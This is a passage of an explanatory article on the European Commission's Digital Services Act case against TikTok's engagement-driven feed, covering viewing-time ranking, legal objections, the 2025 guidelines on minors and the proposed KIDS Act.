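The Commission alleges that TikTok did not adequately assess how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes, and that its measures against them are not "proportionate, reasonable and effective". TikTok had identified some of the problem in its own risk assessments, where it calls such runs of videos "Concentrated Content", but officials say it then failed to analyse the risk properly. The Meta case suggests that leaving such risks out of an assessment is no safer for a platform, because the Commission objected that Meta had not considered certain features at all.

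The possible harms include sadness, anxiety, body dissatisfaction and worsened eating disorders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). The Commission has not publicly estimated how many people suffer them. It doesn't need such an estimate to establish the two breaches, because Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess risks diligently and mitigate them effectively. The case could therefore succeed without showing how far engagement and user benefit diverge across TikTok's users.

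The Commission found that TikTok's "dispersion" software, which is meant to diversify the feed, does not sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm favours users' viewing time "over their choice to see less of certain content".

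The earlier example shows how this might happen. Suppose the user taps "not interested" and this lowers the score of every loneliness video by 0.30. The next one then scores 0.70 and ranks below the cooking video at 0.90. But the feed still shows her an occasional loneliness video, and on two evenings she can't stop watching and finishes one. If each completed view adds 0.15 to the score, the next loneliness video scores 1.00 again and ranks first, even though she told the platform she wasn't interested.

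#### The changes sought

The Commission gives four examples of what TikTok should do: rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make user controls easier to find and use, and regularly test the algorithm. Removing viewing time goes well beyond giving it less weight, and could change the order of the feed considerably. In the example of the loneliness and cooking videos, finishing a video has a weight of 1, a like 2 and a reshare 10. Without the term for finishing, the loneliness video scores 0.40 and the cooking video 0.50, so the cooking video moves to the top.

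However, removing viewing time would not remove engagement from the ranking. The Commission describes both watching and liking as engagement information, but asks TikTok to disable only viewing time. A user who likes every sad video could still end up in a rabbit hole. Viewing time could also affect the ranking indirectly, for example if TikTok used it to predict which videos someone will like. A final decision would have to settle whether disabling it as an "indicator" rules out such uses.

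The Commission has not published a trial showing that people are better off on TikTok without viewing time as a signal. Removing it might make the feed duller for users who have no problem with it, or leave TikTok with too little information about people who never give explicit feedback. In an experiment by Milli and colleagues, the tweets people rated highest made them happier than the engagement feed did, which gives some support for relying on stated preferences. But the experiment measured only immediate reactions, and on another platform.

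The request for regular testing could fill this gap, depending on what TikTok has to test. Counting similar videos in a row would show whether rabbit holes had become rarer, but finding out whether users benefit would require a long randomised comparison of feeds that use viewing time with feeds that don't. The Commission's public description does not specify which tests TikTok has to run.

#### TikTok's reply

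TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how its platform works, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It also said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. It did not specify which statements were wrong, though it may do so in its written reply to the Commission. That reply could include results from TikTok's own tests of dispersion, such as the one that withheld the safeguard from 10% of US users. If dispersion substantially reduced runs of similar videos in that test, the results would be good evidence against the finding that dispersion does not work.

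The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services before any decision. Isola points out that the findings have implications for other large platforms with similar feeds, which have to assess how a single viewing may lead to a harmful sequence. Officials acknowledged that other platforms push users into rabbit holes and said they were looking beyond TikTok, but named no companies.

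### X, YouTube and the fines so far

On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended its existing investigation of X to how the company manages the risks of its recommender systems, including its planned switch to one based on Grok, an AI model (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On the same day the Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok's other functions on X, which had produced sexually explicit images of real people.

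The Commission has so far only requested information from YouTube about its recommender system, which is not an accusation. In October 2024 it asked which parameters YouTube's algorithms use and what role they play in amplifying risks, including addictive behaviour and rabbit holes. A year later it requested more details after reports that harmful content was reaching minors, according to EUbusiness' *Snapchat, YouTube, Apple under EU scrutiny over safety of minors* (2025).

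The Commission does not appear to have followed up with formal proceedings against YouTube. Galissaire reviewed the main cases involving minors in September 2026 and listed TikTok, Meta, Snapchat and four pornography sites, but not YouTube. The absence of proceedings does not show that YouTube's feed serves its users well. The Commission objected that users could easily dismiss the time-management tools at TikTok and Meta, and the same concern may apply to YouTube's bedtime reminders, which YouTube's own staff could not say were working.

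No final decision has yet found that a ranking objective breaches the Digital Services Act. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks on paid accounts, shortcomings in X's advertising archive, and obstacles to researchers' use of public data. TikTok's binding commitments, also from December 2025, concern advertising transparency.

A final decision on ranking is probably still some way off. The Commission's final decision against X came about 17 months after the corresponding preliminary findings. At the same pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in about July 2027, on Meta in December 2027 and on the For You feed in April 2028, more than four years after the proceedings against TikTok began. TikTok will have retrained its models many times by then, so the Commission would need new tests to know whether its evidence still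 described the feed.

### The legal objections

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission's demands would survive in court. In *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Julian Morgan discusses the Meta case and argues that compulsive design is a serious harm but that the legal basis for the Commission's findings is shaky. A public authority may impose a penalty only under a rule clear and precise enough for people to foresee what it requires. Articles 34 and 35 are deliberately open-ended. They don't mention infinite scroll, autoplay or engagement optimisation, so a company could hardly have foreseen from them that it must switch autoplay off by default.

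Morgan adds that the Commission could have removed this doubt. Article 35(3) allows it to publish guidelines on mitigating particular risks after a public consultation, but it has issued none on addictive design. The case law also offers little help, since the EU's General Court, in a 2025 judgment on Amazon, treated systemic risk as a large-scale risk to society and declined to adopt measurable criteria for it.

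This objection is stronger against some of the Commission's demands than others. Article 34 requires platforms to consider the design of their recommender systems, and Article 35 lists adapting those systems as a possible safeguard. Meta could therefore have foreseen that it had to examine its ranking and the data it held on minors' use at night. It is much harder to conclude from either article that viewing time is an unacceptable signal.

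The Commission may avoid that problem by separating the breach from the remedy. It could find that TikTok failed to assess rabbit holes and that its safeguards do not work, and treat removing viewing time from the ranking as one way to comply. TikTok could then keep using viewing time if it showed that another change worked. Such a decision would be easier to defend in court, but it would not establish that ranking by viewing time is itself unlawful.

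Lievens and colleagues see a firmer basis in the Act, arguing that addictive features fall within the risks it covers to fundamental rights, minors and well-being, and that two of its recitals confirm this. They also cite the Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors, which cover several of the features by name. But the Commission published those guidelines more than a year after it opened the proceedings against TikTok and Meta, so they are weak evidence of what either company should have known before then.

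Morgan also objects to how the Commission uses its press releases. Preliminary findings propose a specific remedy long before a court can rule on it, and the company can avoid years of litigation by offering voluntary changes. He sees this as the start of a mostly private negotiation. He adds that the announcements let the Commission look decisive while member states debate their own social media bans, and that it keeps the political benefit even if it later loses in court.

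The second charge is difficult to prove, because the Commission would announce its findings even if it acted only on the evidence. The first is stronger, because the public usually sees a short announcement and not the evidence behind it. The Commission has to redact its findings before publishing them, and a month after the February announcement it had not yet published them. Readers therefore know that it considers TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective, but not what it measured.

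A negotiated outcome could still be good for users, partly because it can come sooner. TikTok gave up its rewards programme within 15 weeks, while X's fine came about two years after the investigation began. But a company might offer visible changes, such as a better break reminder, and keep the same ranking objective. Commitments would be more useful if they required the company to publish the effect of each change on late-night use and on what users say about their feeds.

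Morgan would rather have the Commission consult the public and publish guidelines before it enforces the rules. That would make decisions easier to predict and defend, but it would leave the current feeds in place for longer. The Commission could shorten this delay by drafting the guidelines while the cases continue.

### The 2025 guidelines on minors

The Commission already has more specific guidelines on minors, dating from July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them as a "reference" for judging compliance, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface*. The Commission relied on them in the July 2026 findings about minors' accounts on TikTok.

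The guidelines recommend that recommender systems prioritize explicit signals from minors over implicit ones such as viewing time. They also advise against exposing minors to persuasive features that are aimed mainly at engagement and may lead to overuse, including endless scrolling and autoplay. Autoplay and push notifications should be off by default, and notifications should never arrive during a child's core sleeping hours. The Commission encourages platforms to extend these protections to adults, but Article 28 covers only minors.

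Allowing platforms to comply by other means has a clear advantage for ranking, because nobody yet knows which mix of signals serves children best. But it also lets a company keep an engagement-based feed and argue that its other safeguards are enough, which the Commission must then disprove case by case.

### The proposed KIDS Act

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would make some of these recommendations binding. Dreyer explains in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that it concentrates on the design of services rather than the content they carry. Article 9 would forbid social media and video-sharing platforms to operate in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Because of the word "likely", the ban would cover a company that wants to serve children but ranks content by a poor proxy for their benefit.

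Officials say their TikTok investigation directly inspired another provision, a ban on relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes a stricter rule that requires recommender systems to drop implicit engagement signals for minors altogether. A platform could satisfy a ban on sole reliance by adding a token extra signal and still use viewing time, which the stricter rule would prohibit.

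In 2025, a committee of the European Parliament called for a complete ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports. The ban would rule out using likes and reshares as well as viewing time. It would also remove useful information, since a child who finishes every video about volcanoes probably likes volcanoes. A rule requiring platforms to show that their ranking serves children would be harder to satisfy with a token change, but it would need an agreed way to measure how well the ranking serves them.

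The proposal could also affect adults. According to Galissaire, its design rules apply by default unless the platform has confirmed with an age check that the user is over 18. An adult who declined the check would get the protections meant for minors, perhaps including the different ranking. If enough adults declined, platforms would have a large group of users whose feeds rely less on engagement, and could compare them with everyone else. The comparison would be imperfect because people who refuse age checks may differ from those who accept them.

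The age limits have drawn the most attention. Children under 15 could not open their own accounts on the services covered, but parents could set up restricted accounts for those aged 13 and 14, with at most an hour of use a day. The features that bring a service under this limit include profiling-based recommendations and a design that encourages heavy use. Dreyer notes that every large platform currently has at least one of the listed features. Removing profiling alone would therefore not free a platform from the age limit, which weakens the incentive to change only the recommender system.

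The Commission would supervise the largest platforms through the existing Digital Services Act framework. They would also have to file audited compliance plans within 30 days, according to Rijo. If auditors took the same approach as in the first audits under the Act, they might confirm that a platform uses an additional signal without checking whether that signal ever changes what a child sees.

A second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, followed in autumn 2026 and covers consumers generally. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. TikTok and Meta could cite this to argue that the Commission would not need new laws if the Digital Services Act already prohibited such design. The Commission can reply that legislators often spell out a general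 duty that already exists.

The KIDS Act still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). They could tighten, weaken or remove its rule on engagement signals. Until they adopt a text, no binding EU rule specifically restricts using viewing time to rank what a child sees.
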